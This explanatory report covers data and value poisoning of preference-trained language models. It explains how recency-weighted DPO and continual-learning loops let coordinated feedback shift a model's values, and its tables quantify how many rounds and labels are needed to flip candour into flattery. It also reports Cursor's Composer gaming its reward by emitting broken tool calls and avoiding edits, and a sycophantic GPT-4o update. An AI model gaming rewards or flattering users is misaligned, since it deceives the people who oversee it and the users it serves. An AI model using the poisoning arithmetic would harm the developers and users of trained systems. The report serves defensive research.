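# Recency-weighted preference training as a target for value poisoning

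## What does it mean to poison a model's values through feedback?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and developers then train it further to answer questions usefully. Part of this later training relies on people's judgements of which answer is better. The best-known way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method mostly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down as rules. Examples include tact and the readiness to tell a user that an idea is bad.

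The judgements come from people, some of whom may want a different model from the one the developer wants. Someone who submits judgements to change the model is attempting data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. If they aim to shift the model's general priorities, the attempt is value poisoning.

### From one judgement to a trained model

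Preference data record which of two answers a person preferred, or whether a person approved of a single answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a pair of answers that can serve as an example. A user shares a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room and asks what the assistant thinks. The candid answer praises the poem's odd specificity, notes that it departs from the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and suggests adding a sensory detail. The flattering answer only praises the poem, and OpenAI marks it as a violation because it never mentions the pattern.

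As preference data, this becomes a prompt, two answers and a label marking the candid answer as preferred to the flattering one. The label means only that the candid answer was judged better than the alternative shown, not that it is the best possible answer. A person who enjoyed the praise might well choose the flattering answer instead. That record would look exactly like one from an attacker who wants more flattery, because it doesn't include the rater's intent.

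To learn from thousands of such records, developers usually assume a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

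A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, its estimate of r. Developers train it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs. This loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. In RLHF proper, the main language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

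Unchecked, this last step can go wrong, because a reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the language model from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form, with π for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the reference model's:

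π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

A large β keeps the model near its starting point. A small β lets the reward dominate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can turn this formula round and write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward normalising constant cancels, because only differences in reward matter. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning step. For a pair in which a person preferred A to B, the loss is

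−log σ( β·log[π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − β·log[π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)] )

Training lowers the loss by making A more probable relative to B than it was under the reference model. The reference model still acts as an anchor, since the loss depends only on how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's, scaled by β.

In DPO, each preference pair pulls on the model more strongly the worse the model currently ranks it. If training has already produced an implied reward gap of 2 in favour of candour on the haiku, one more label for candour pulls with strength σ(−2), about 0.12, while a label for flattery pulls with strength σ(2), about 0.88, or roughly seven times as much. Any logistic fit settles on the right proportions this way, so this is not a defect in DPO. But a well-trained value lasts only while the training data keeps including enough honest labels to outnumber the contrary ones.

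### A fact, a trigger or a value

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It lists RLHF among the exposed stages of training because developers may deliberately gather RLHF data from many people. Attackers can use this access in quite different ways, which affects how anyone would notice the poisoning.

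The narrowest target for poisoning is a single factual claim. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used feedback to make a model assert that the wag, an animal they had invented, exists. This kind of damage is easy to check for once someone knows which question to ask.

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt, so testers who never mention the trigger will see a normal model. Early triggers were odd strings of characters, but later ones can be ordinary subjects. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the trigger is the topic of AI, and the poisoned preference pairs teach the model to take a negative stance on it even when the user has not asked for an opinion. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) specifies an attack by four components: the poisoned data, the trigger,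 the behaviour the attacker wants and the manner of deployment.

Value poisoning needs no trigger, and no single question exposes it. Some published attacks are close to value poisoning. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, more often and in a chosen tone, whatever the prompt. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poisoning that induces bias or censorship towards a topic or a group of users while the model behaves properly elsewhere. Both concern an attitude to something specific, whereas the balance between candour and flattery is broader and affects feedback on poems, business plans, medical worries and code.

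One can still measure it by taking a large set of prompts in which users show work with a real flaw and computing the average probability that the model's reply mentions the flaw. Value poisoning succeeds if that average moves in the direction the attacker wants on prompts the attacker never touched. But this average has no obviously correct level. Reasonable people differ over how blunt an assistant should be about a beginner's poem, so a fall from 80 to 70 per cent might reflect an attack, a change in taste or an improvement.

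Honest data already push in both directions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines whether sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth, arises because people's comparisons favour agreement, the learned reward picks up that bias, and training against the reward amplifies it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies the first step. Across three collections of preference data, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An attacker who favours flattery would therefore be adding to a pattern that already exists in places for innocent reasons, which makes the attack harder to detect than a false claim about wags.

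### What the attacker can do

For a system that keeps learning from its users, the relevant attacker can add feedback but cannot edit what the developer has stored. Much of the literature assumes a different attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study someone who can reverse up to K labels in a finished dataset, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such an attacker must work with the dataset's fixed comparisons and cannot generate new ones. Part of Yang and colleagues' analysis still applies. In a simplified model whose scores are linear in an answer's features, they show that reversing a label changes that pair's influence on the model by β times the difference between the two answers' features. Reversals therefore have the largest effect on pairs whose answers differ sharply,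 and an attacker can target those pairs, unlike careless annotators, whose errors fall on all kinds of pairs.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) is the formal treatment closest to the add-only case. The attacker looks for the smallest number of extra pairs that will bring the trained model within a set distance of a target model. That number depends partly on the reference model. The results suggest that the farther the target is from the reference, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, compared with RLHF.

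An attacker may run many accounts, so counting labels is more useful than counting people. A round is one period of collecting feedback and updating the model. The attacker share, ν, is the fraction of a round's new labels that the attacker controls. If the attacker's accounts supply 1,000 of the 100,000 new labels in a round, ν is 1 per cent.

The haiku shows what ν does in the simplest possible case, with one pair, one round and no older data. Suppose 70 per cent of honest labels favour the candid answer and every label from the attacker favours the flattering one. Candour's share of all labels is then 0.7 × (1 − ν), and the reward gap that fits those labels best is the logarithm of the odds:

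| Attacker share ν | Labels favouring candour | Fitted reward gap | Trained model's probability of the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | above 99.9% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 | 99.5% |
| 30% | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |
| 35% | 45.5% | −0.18 | 14% |

The last column assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces only these two answers, with equal probability. Small attacks barely change the values in this column, but once ν passes two sevenths, about 29 per cent, the model quickly switches to favouring the attacker's answer. This is because a low β makes the model strongly favour an answer that has only a slim majority of the labels. An attacker needs a smaller share of the labels when honest opinion is more evenly divided. If it had split 55 to 45, just over 9 per cent would have been enough.

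Real training is more complicated than the table, mainly because a model does not store a separate score for every answer. Labels on one poem change the model's behaviour on other poems, and perhaps on business plans too. Value poisoning depends on that spread, but honest labels on other prompts spread in the same way and counteract the poisoned ones. Only experiments on how much poisoned preference data changes an actual model can show which effect is stronger.

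Attackers also differ in whether they can supply the answers as well as the labels. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' study, the attacker adds whole preference pairs, using another language model to write the replies as needed. This is realistic where developers download public datasets. One of the two datasets they poisoned, Stanford Human Preferences, takes its labels from votes on Reddit, where anyone can post a reply and then vote on it. A user of a commercial chatbot has less control. In Hillel and colleagues' threat model, the attacker chooses the prompt and the label, but the model writes every answer. To plant a false fact, the user must first get the model to state it some of the time, so that they can approve those answers.

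This restriction protects a value like candour less than it seems to, because models produce flattering answers without being asked to, and an attacker who can only click therefore has plenty to reward. The harder part is outweighing feedback from honest users, many of whom rate answers about their own work, whereas hardly any will ever rate an answer about wags.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about it, from black-box attackers, who see only what an ordinary user sees, with gray-box cases in between. Nika and colleagues assume full knowledge, which is useful for working out the worst case. A more likely attacker has read the published research and knows roughly which training method the developer uses, and perhaps how often it updates the model, but has no access to the model's parameters or to other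 people's labels.

All of this assumes that user feedback reaches training. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate most of the data for the most popular models, and that some applications use their users' choices only to compare models. If a company trains only on paid labels, the attacker would have to work for the supplier or corrupt someone who does.

### Why the age of a label might matter

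Developers have had a fairly good reason to regard user feedback as low-risk, because a few hostile labels have little effect among a great many honest ones. This protection depends on how much weight each label gets. The losses above weight every pair equally regardless of age, so a new label is only one among all those the developer has ever collected. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that people's preferences change and that stale labels then mislead the model, so they propose giving older pairs less weight. Recency weighting is any arrangement that has this effect, whether or not it is deliberate.

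An attacker who can only add feedback benefits when training gives older labels less weight, because old honest labels then do less to offset each new hostile one. But hostile labels lose weight at the same rate, so a poisoned value might fade unless someone keeps adding them. If the developer starts each round from the previous round's model and uses that model as the new reference, the penalty for diverging from the reference limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves over many rounds. Whether a coordinated group could use these properties to steer a model's values, in one burst or through small, unnoticed steps, depends first on how much recency weighting real training schemes contain.

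## How do training schemes come to favour recent feedback?

A developer can favour recent feedback on purpose by discounting older feedback in the training loss. The order in which a model is trained on its data can also have this effect without anyone intending it. The deliberate method is easier to analyse because a single number controls the discount.

### Weighting labels by age

Preference data accumulate over months or years. Son and colleagues note that new information, a different mix of raters or a change in fashion can alter preferences in that time. Ordinary DPO treats the conflict between old and new labels as noise and learns something like the average.

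Their method, non-stationary DPO, attaches to every pair the round t in which a person judged it. It then lets the reward depend on the round as well as on the answer, which turns the Bradley–Terry formula into

P(A preferred to B in round t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

Estimating a separate reward for every round would take far more labels than most developers have, and the method doesn't attempt it. It estimates only the reward at the present round, T, and treats older labels as weaker evidence about it. In practice this means taking the DPO loss of each pair and multiplying it by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

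total loss = sum over all pairs of γ^(T−t−1) · (DPO loss of the pair)

The newest labels come from round T−1, so their exponent is zero and they get full weight. Each additional round of age multiplies the weight by γ. The method approaches ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1, and it requires no more computation than ordinary DPO.

A sliding window is the blunter alternative. It trains on the most recent rounds at full weight and drops everything older.

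| Age of the label in rounds | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.95 | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight in a 33-round window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% | 100% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% | 100% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 99 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% | 0% |

How quickly these weights shrink in calendar time depends on how long a round lasts. At γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 rounds. That is about three months if the developer updates the model weekly, and less than three days if a round takes five hours.

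The haiku from the previous section shows why training schemes discount older feedback. Suppose that 70 per cent of people preferred the flattering reply for 80 rounds, then 70 per cent preferred the candid one for the last 20. If all rounds are the same size and have equal weight, the candid reply gets 38 per cent of the labels and the trained model flatters. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 rounds carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, which raises the candid reply's weighted share to about 56 per cent, and the model follows current opinion.

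Son and colleagues apply the method to a stored dataset, keep the reference model fixed, and deploy the result without further learning. The old labels therefore remain in the dataset with low weights. A developer who came to distrust the last month's feedback could change the weights and retrain, which is much harder when the training process itself favours recent feedback.

### How fast should old labels fade?

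If γ is too low, the model in effect learns from a few recent labels and fits their noise. If it is too high, outdated labels bias the model towards what people used to want. Son and colleagues' analysis splits the error in the same way, into a learning term and a tracking term.

To balance the two, they need some limit on how much preferences can change. They describe the preferences of each round by a list of d numbers, θ, and measure how far the list moves from one round to the next. The drift budget B_T is an upper limit on the sum of these movements:

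‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

Only the total matters. Opinion may use up the whole budget in one jump or spread it evenly over a hundred rounds. The recommended discount factor is then

γ = 1 − (B_T / (d·T))^(1/2)

More drift calls for a lower γ, which discounts older feedback faster. If the same drift is spread over more rounds, γ can be higher.

One of the paper's test problems has eight parameters, and its true preferences make a quarter turn over 100 rounds, with a total length of about 3.14. For these numbers, the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. With four times as much drift, γ would be about 0.87.

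With this choice of γ, Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the gap at the present round between the reward of a perfectly informed model and that of the trained model. The bound grows in proportion to d and to the square root of the drift budget. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Comparable bounds for preferences that never change shrink with the square root, so halving them takes only four times as many. The fourth-root dependence also appears in earlier work on labels that are wrong at a known rate.

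The proof covers models whose scores are linear in an answer's features, and it takes the drift budget as known, although nobody running a chatbot knows how far its users' preferences will move next year. The proof also assumes that each round's labels reflect the true preferences of that round, so labels from a coordinated campaign would count as another change in what people want. A developer who set γ by watching how far the labels had moved would then respond to the campaign by discounting older labels faster.

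### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues also used the quarter-turn problem to compare the discount with a sliding window. Each round supplied 20 labels. Preferences stayed constant for the first third of the rounds, turned during the second third and stayed constant in the last. With any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, the trained model ranked more than 80 per cent of new pairs correctly. The sliding window was more sensitive to its setting. It did best at about 33 rounds, the length of the final stable period. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse, while a 10-round window reached similar accuracy but trained more slowly. They tested the window only on this problem, not on a language model.

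The language-model tests used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, and three kinds of dataset built with controlled drift. The score was the share of held-out pairs that the trained model ranked as the current raters would, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

The first dataset came from survey questions about global issues, with recorded answers from people in different countries. The labels matched American opinion for 33 rounds, shifted gradually over the next 33, and then matched opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Son and colleagues kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. Non-stationary DPO with γ = 0.95 scored above 60 per cent, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignore time. Adding the round number to each prompt, to help ordinary DPO learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

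The second set, which had 10,000 training pairs, tested a sudden change in preferences. One reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs until another, ArmoRM, replaced it at round 51, 66 or 81 of 100. The experimenters also varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed, from half to all. Ordinary DPO did about as well as the discounted version when the models disagreed on up to 70 per cent of pairs. Above that, ordinary DPO kept learning the old preferences, and it fell further behind the later the switch came, because fewer labels reflected the new preferences.

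In the last set, the labels changed from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, two goals that often conflict, for example when someone asks how best to rob a shop. Discounting again helped most when the change was late and large. Its lead was as much as 20 percentage points across the tests of sudden change, and over 10 points when the labels shifted gradually. But for the sudden switches, the experimenters had set γ using the round when the switch occurred. For a switch at round 80, their formula gives a γ of about 0.77, so labels from before the switch have less than 1 per cent of a fresh label's weight. A developer who doesn't know when opinion changed, or whether it did, could not tune the method so well.

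When preferences did not drift, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO, and Son and colleagues conclude that a developer who is unsure whether drift has occurred loses nothing by using it. That conclusion holds only for honestly labelled data. None of the experiments included an attacker, and the labels in the final rounds were correct by design. A group that supplied every label in the last 20 rounds could have produced the same kind of dataset, and the method would have followed that group's preferences just as well.

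### Recency as a by-product of training in batches

A developer who has never heard of discount factors may still end up with one. Suppose the model starts each round where the last one ended and trains only on the new labels. In the simplest picture, each round moves the model a fraction α of the way from its current position towards what that round's labels favour:

new position = (1 − α) · old position + α · (what the new labels favour)

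After repeated updates of this kind, feedback from k rounds ago has influence α(1 − α)^k, which is an exponential discount with γ = 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the model's original position accounts for only 12 per cent of its position after 20 rounds.

In neural networks, the implied γ can differ from one subject to another, because new labels overwrite what the network learned from old ones most where the two concern similar prompts, and may leave the rest nearly untouched. It also depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. Forgetting is well established. Kongsilp (2026) notes in *Learning through Discernment* that early work on neural networks found that they lose earlier skills when trained on a sequence of tasks, and that language models show the same loss during repeated fine-tuning. Training an adapter, a small add-on to the model, instead of all the model's parameters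 reduces both how much the model forgets and how much it learns.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples into each new round. How much it helps depends on which examples the developer stores. In Kongsilp's experiments, a small language model did 30 simulated tasks a day, such as finding products in an online shop, and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Replay was meant to preserve older lessons, but it used a sliding window of the 150 most recent examples. In the shop, that came to roughly 40 to 50 accepted attempts, or as little as a day and a half of work.

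Kongsilp ran 127 such simulations, some lasting a simulated year. One version of the judge mistook users' polite thanks for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after learning from those mistakes on the first night. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs near the best achievable level for two weeks. Those runs then declined because they had too few lessons, although the lessons were still clean. Across 97 runs, models generally ended up worse when more of the accepted lessons were failed attempts (a strong rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures and the outcome). The models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so the speed of collapse is weak evidence about a large commercial system. Still, the wrong approvals came from users who were only being polite, and such a short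 window contained very few honest successes to outweigh them.

Developers also collect fresh feedback because, as the language model trains, its answers move away from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) therefore updates the reward model at fixed intervals, for instance every few hundred training steps. It samples answers from the latest version of the language model, has an expert model grade them, fine-tunes the reward model on those grades and then resumes training. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 used a similar but slower approach, collecting human feedback in weekly batches. Developers can avoid most of the recency that comes from fine-tuning only on the newest grades by retraining the reward model on all the accumulated data each time.

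### Loops that learn only from current users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has the fastest published training cycles. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In 2025, when the model handled over 400 million requests a day, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company turned these choices into training data.

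In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

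The training method, a policy gradient, lets the model vary its behaviour at random and then makes the behaviours that earned more reward more likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version of the model being updated. After each update, the existing feedback applies to the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect feedback again, which took between one and a half and two hours in 2025.

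*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, points out that the data here go stale because of the algorithm and not because users have changed their minds. The effect on old feedback is more drastic than in non-stationary DPO, because each batch counts for one update and then has no weight. After that, its effect remains only in the model's parameters, which later batches can overwrite.

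*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. Before deployment, the new version must pass a release gate, which requires it to complete a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, without a significant drop in performance. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions a day.

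Comparisons on live users showed modest gains. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches, which gives some protection against a few hostile accounts. That protection would weaken if Cursor tailored versions of Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work, an idea raised in the same post, because each version would learn from far fewer users.

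The loop also taught Composer to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model has to issue a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so a failed task that contained one never counted against the model. Cursor fixed this by treating those examples as negative.

Composer also developed a subtler habit. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not lower its reward. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and it edited code less often. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward would have stopped the trend. Cursor noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

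Neither case involved a hostile user. The second still comes close to a change in values, because a preference for asking over acting affects nearly every task a programmer might set. Approval from ordinary users also contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

Even at Cursor, live feedback was one of several layers of training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main stage of reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks, with no prompt used twice. In a talk published as AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described a slower route, in which the company uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comments and choices between versions to decide which weaknesses to test for and which training tasks to build next. Recent complaints still shape the next model this way, but people and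 other models interpret them first. Cursor now presents a different model, Grok 4.7, as its most capable, so the five-hour cycle of March 2026 may not describe how its leading product is trained today.

A model can learn from users without relying mainly on recent feedback. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model for developers at Tencent Cloud on the corrections that programmers made to its suggestions. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The main training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and the team attributes the gains to better ways of extracting and filtering those examples. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method closer to Cursor's cycle, in which the improved model goes back to users and gathers experience for its next round of training, but the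 paper describes research rather than a commercial product.

Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained using static datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months, and Behdin and colleagues drew the same contrast in 2026. The clearest evidence of rapid learning from live users therefore comes from one company and one kind of work, programming, where a user's reaction usually reflects the usefulness of the code more than tact or honesty.

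### What old labels get wrong

The argument for giving up old feedback is strong. Behdin and colleagues list several ways in which the world changes after a model's release. Some changes have nothing to do with the model, such as new software libraries or regulations. The model causes others, as when a recommendation system alters the tastes it is meant to predict. The people in charge may also change their goals, for example by tightening a safety policy. A company that did so but kept training on all its old labels at full weight would be training on thousands of labels that favour the behaviour it had just ruled out. Son and colleagues' test with helpfulness and safety labels represents this situation, and ordinary DPO handled it badly.

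Outside language models, continual learning has already paid for itself. According to Behdin and colleagues, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system in 2021 that kept learning how to match drivers with riders while in use. Every match moves a driver somewhere else and so changes the next decision. The system brought in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year. Lyft's engineers conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive live experiments before releasing it everywhere. The system's reward came from real journeys, which are costly to fake, whereas users can give a language model a thumbs-up for free.

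The case for an age discount is weaker where opinion has not changed, because the discount applies to every label alike. A label about how to answer a dangerous request expires as fast as one about this year's slang. *PEARL* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in which only some users change their minds and the system should forget selectively. In one of its simulations, 75 per cent of users reverse their preferences over three rounds of training and then settle. Every method did badly during the change. The selective method overtook a simpler one in the fourth round and was 3.6 points ahead after ten. Knowing whose preferences have changed, or on which subjects, therefore seems useful, and a single γ does not contain that information.

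## How much extra influence does a recent label give an attacker?

When older labels are discounted, an attacker's influence depends on when their labels arrive as well as how many they submit. Suppose the developer has T rounds of feedback, with the same number of labels in each. The attacker supplies a share ν of the labels in the last k rounds and none before.

### The attacker's share of the weight

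The last k rounds have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on down to γ^(k−1), which add up to (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). The weights of all T rounds add up to (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). The attacker holds a fraction ν of the first sum, so their share of the total weight is

W = ν · (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ^T)

If every label counted equally, their share would be νk/T.

Several of Son and colleagues' tests use γ = 0.95 and 100 rounds. With these settings, the whole dataset has the same total weight as 19.9 fresh rounds, so the newest round carries 5 per cent of the weight instead of the 1 per cent it would carry if all rounds were weighted equally.

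| Most recent rounds | Share of weight at γ = 0.95 | Share under equal weighting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 65% | 20% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 93% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Adding up weights is a reasonable way to measure influence, at least in Yang and colleagues' linear model, where the effect of reversing a label stays the same throughout training and a discount shrinks it in proportion. Summed weights are a less accurate measure for a label that the attacker adds, because its effect also depends on how far the model's prediction is from that label.

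Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue for describing attacks by their timing. They measure how long before the end of data collection the first poisoned sample appeared, which they call earliness, and how long the attack lasted. The number of poisoned samples is a poor guide to effort because one person can pose as many users, but nobody can backdate a label. This limit protects the developer less when older labels are discounted, because the past rounds that the attacker cannot reach have little weight.

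### How many rounds it takes to flip a preference

In the haiku example, if 80 per cent of honest raters prefer the candid reply and all the attacker's labels favour the flattering one, the candid reply's share of the weight is 0.8 × (1 − W). This drops below half once W passes 37.5 per cent. At γ = 0.95, fully controlling nine rounds gives the attacker 37.2 per cent of the weight, just below that threshold, and a tenth round flips the fitted preference. Under equal weighting, the attacker would need 38 rounds.

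| Attacker share of each round (ν) | Rounds needed at γ = 0.95 | Rounds needed under equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 38 |
| 75% | 14 | 51 |
| 50% | 27 | 76 |
| 40% | 53 | 94 |
| 37.5% or less | never | never |

Under equal weighting, the attacker needs about 38 rounds' worth of labels, however they spread them out. With the discount, they need 10 rounds' worth if they control every label, but about 21 if they control 40 per cent, because their early labels lose weight while they submit the later ones.

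An attacker who can only add feedback can control a whole round only if nobody else rates that kind of answer. If honest labels keep arriving at the usual rate, the attacker has to outnumber them. To flip the preference in a single final round, the attacker would need about 12 labels for every honest label in that round, compared with 60 under equal weighting. Over ten rounds, the ratios fall to 1.5 and 6. An attacker could not reach a ratio of 12 on a popular subject, but on one that only five people rate in a week, it would take 60 clicks.

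### Steady attackers gain nothing, and late ones soon fade

An attacker who supplies a constant share of the labels from the start gains nothing from the discount, because k equals T, the fraction in the formula cancels, and W equals ν. A group that supplies 10 per cent of the labels in every round has 10 per cent of the weight at any γ. An attacker who controlled the first 50 rounds and then left would keep 7 per cent of the weight with the discount, compared with 50 per cent without it.

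The same decay helps the developer once an attack stops. At γ = 0.95, the attacker's weight then halves about every 13.5 rounds. If an attacker controls 20 rounds outright and reaches 65 per cent of the weight, candour regains its majority after 11 honest rounds, which take eleven weeks with weekly updates or a little over two days with five-hour ones. Under equal weighting, the attacker would need 65 rounds to build up as much weight, and honest raters would need 74 more to undo the damage. To make the flip last under the discount, an attacker has to keep supplying more than 37.5 per cent of new labels on average.

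These recovery times assume that the developer retrains from the same clean starting model each time and that every new pair offers raters a real choice between candour and flattery. They also leave out any influence from prompts other than the haiku.

### Which honest labels compete with the attacker's?

In a large dataset, most honest labels concern subjects other than the one an attacker targets. In one DPO run in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 10 per cent of the pairs favoured answers critical of AI. One model preferred the attacker's answer on 1.3 per cent of those pairs before training and 99.6 per cent afterwards, and a second model went from 6.5 to 98.7 per cent. The attacker's pairs were a small minority of the data, but no honest labels contradicted them. The behaviour carried over much less to new prompts.

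Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel a planted claim because most of it is irrelevant to that claim. The ν in the formula is therefore best measured as the attacker's share of labels on the same or similar subjects. For a narrow target, this share may be close to 100 per cent even when the attacker supplies a tiny part of all feedback. A value such as candour comes up in many subjects, so more honest labels would counteract the attacker's.

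Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly tested how a group's share of the training data affects a model's opinions. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and rewrote each training question in 25 ways. They then built 11 datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and in some runs followed this with DPO, reinforcement learning or both.

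On questions that the training data covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data, as the one-pair calculation would suggest. Their answers to other questions also shifted, mainly as the mixture moved between 30 and 70 per cent. Value poisoning depends on this kind of spread. In the haiku example, ten rounds fully controlled by the attacker reduce candour's share of the weight from 80 to 72 per cent under equal weighting, but to 48 per cent at γ = 0.95, well inside the range where Liu and colleagues found opinions spreading to new questions. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the proportions in the data, so a narrow majority had a milder effect.

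Adding honest data can make poison work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the experimenters added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael.

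They propose that the model needs the ordinary lists as a contrast to learn whether the odd feature of the data belongs to the task or to the name. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect peaked when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned and vanished when all of them were, so giving poisoned examples a larger share of the weight doesn't always strengthen the effect.

Clarke and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and the German effect disappeared when they removed the name from the poisoned examples. Value poisoning could create a trigger by accident if all the hostile labels came from one kind of prompt, such as poems about hotels. Honest labels on other poems might then teach the model to flatter only people who write poems about hotels. The attacker would have failed, but the flattery would also be harder for a tester to find.

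### What the starting model resists

The flip at 37.5 per cent assumes that the reference model favours neither reply. DPO adds the fitted reward gap, divided by β, to the reference model's log-odds. If the reference model already gives the candid reply 90 per cent of the time and β is 0.1, the attacker needs 44 per cent of the weight, or 12 fully controlled rounds at γ = 0.95. With β = 1, they need 87.5 per cent, or 40 rounds.

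A stronger anchor therefore protects better against attacks, but it reduces the effect of honest changes of opinion just as much. Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for a quadratic penalty on the model's parameters, which can limit how far an attack moves the model but also shifts it away from what clean data alone would have produced.

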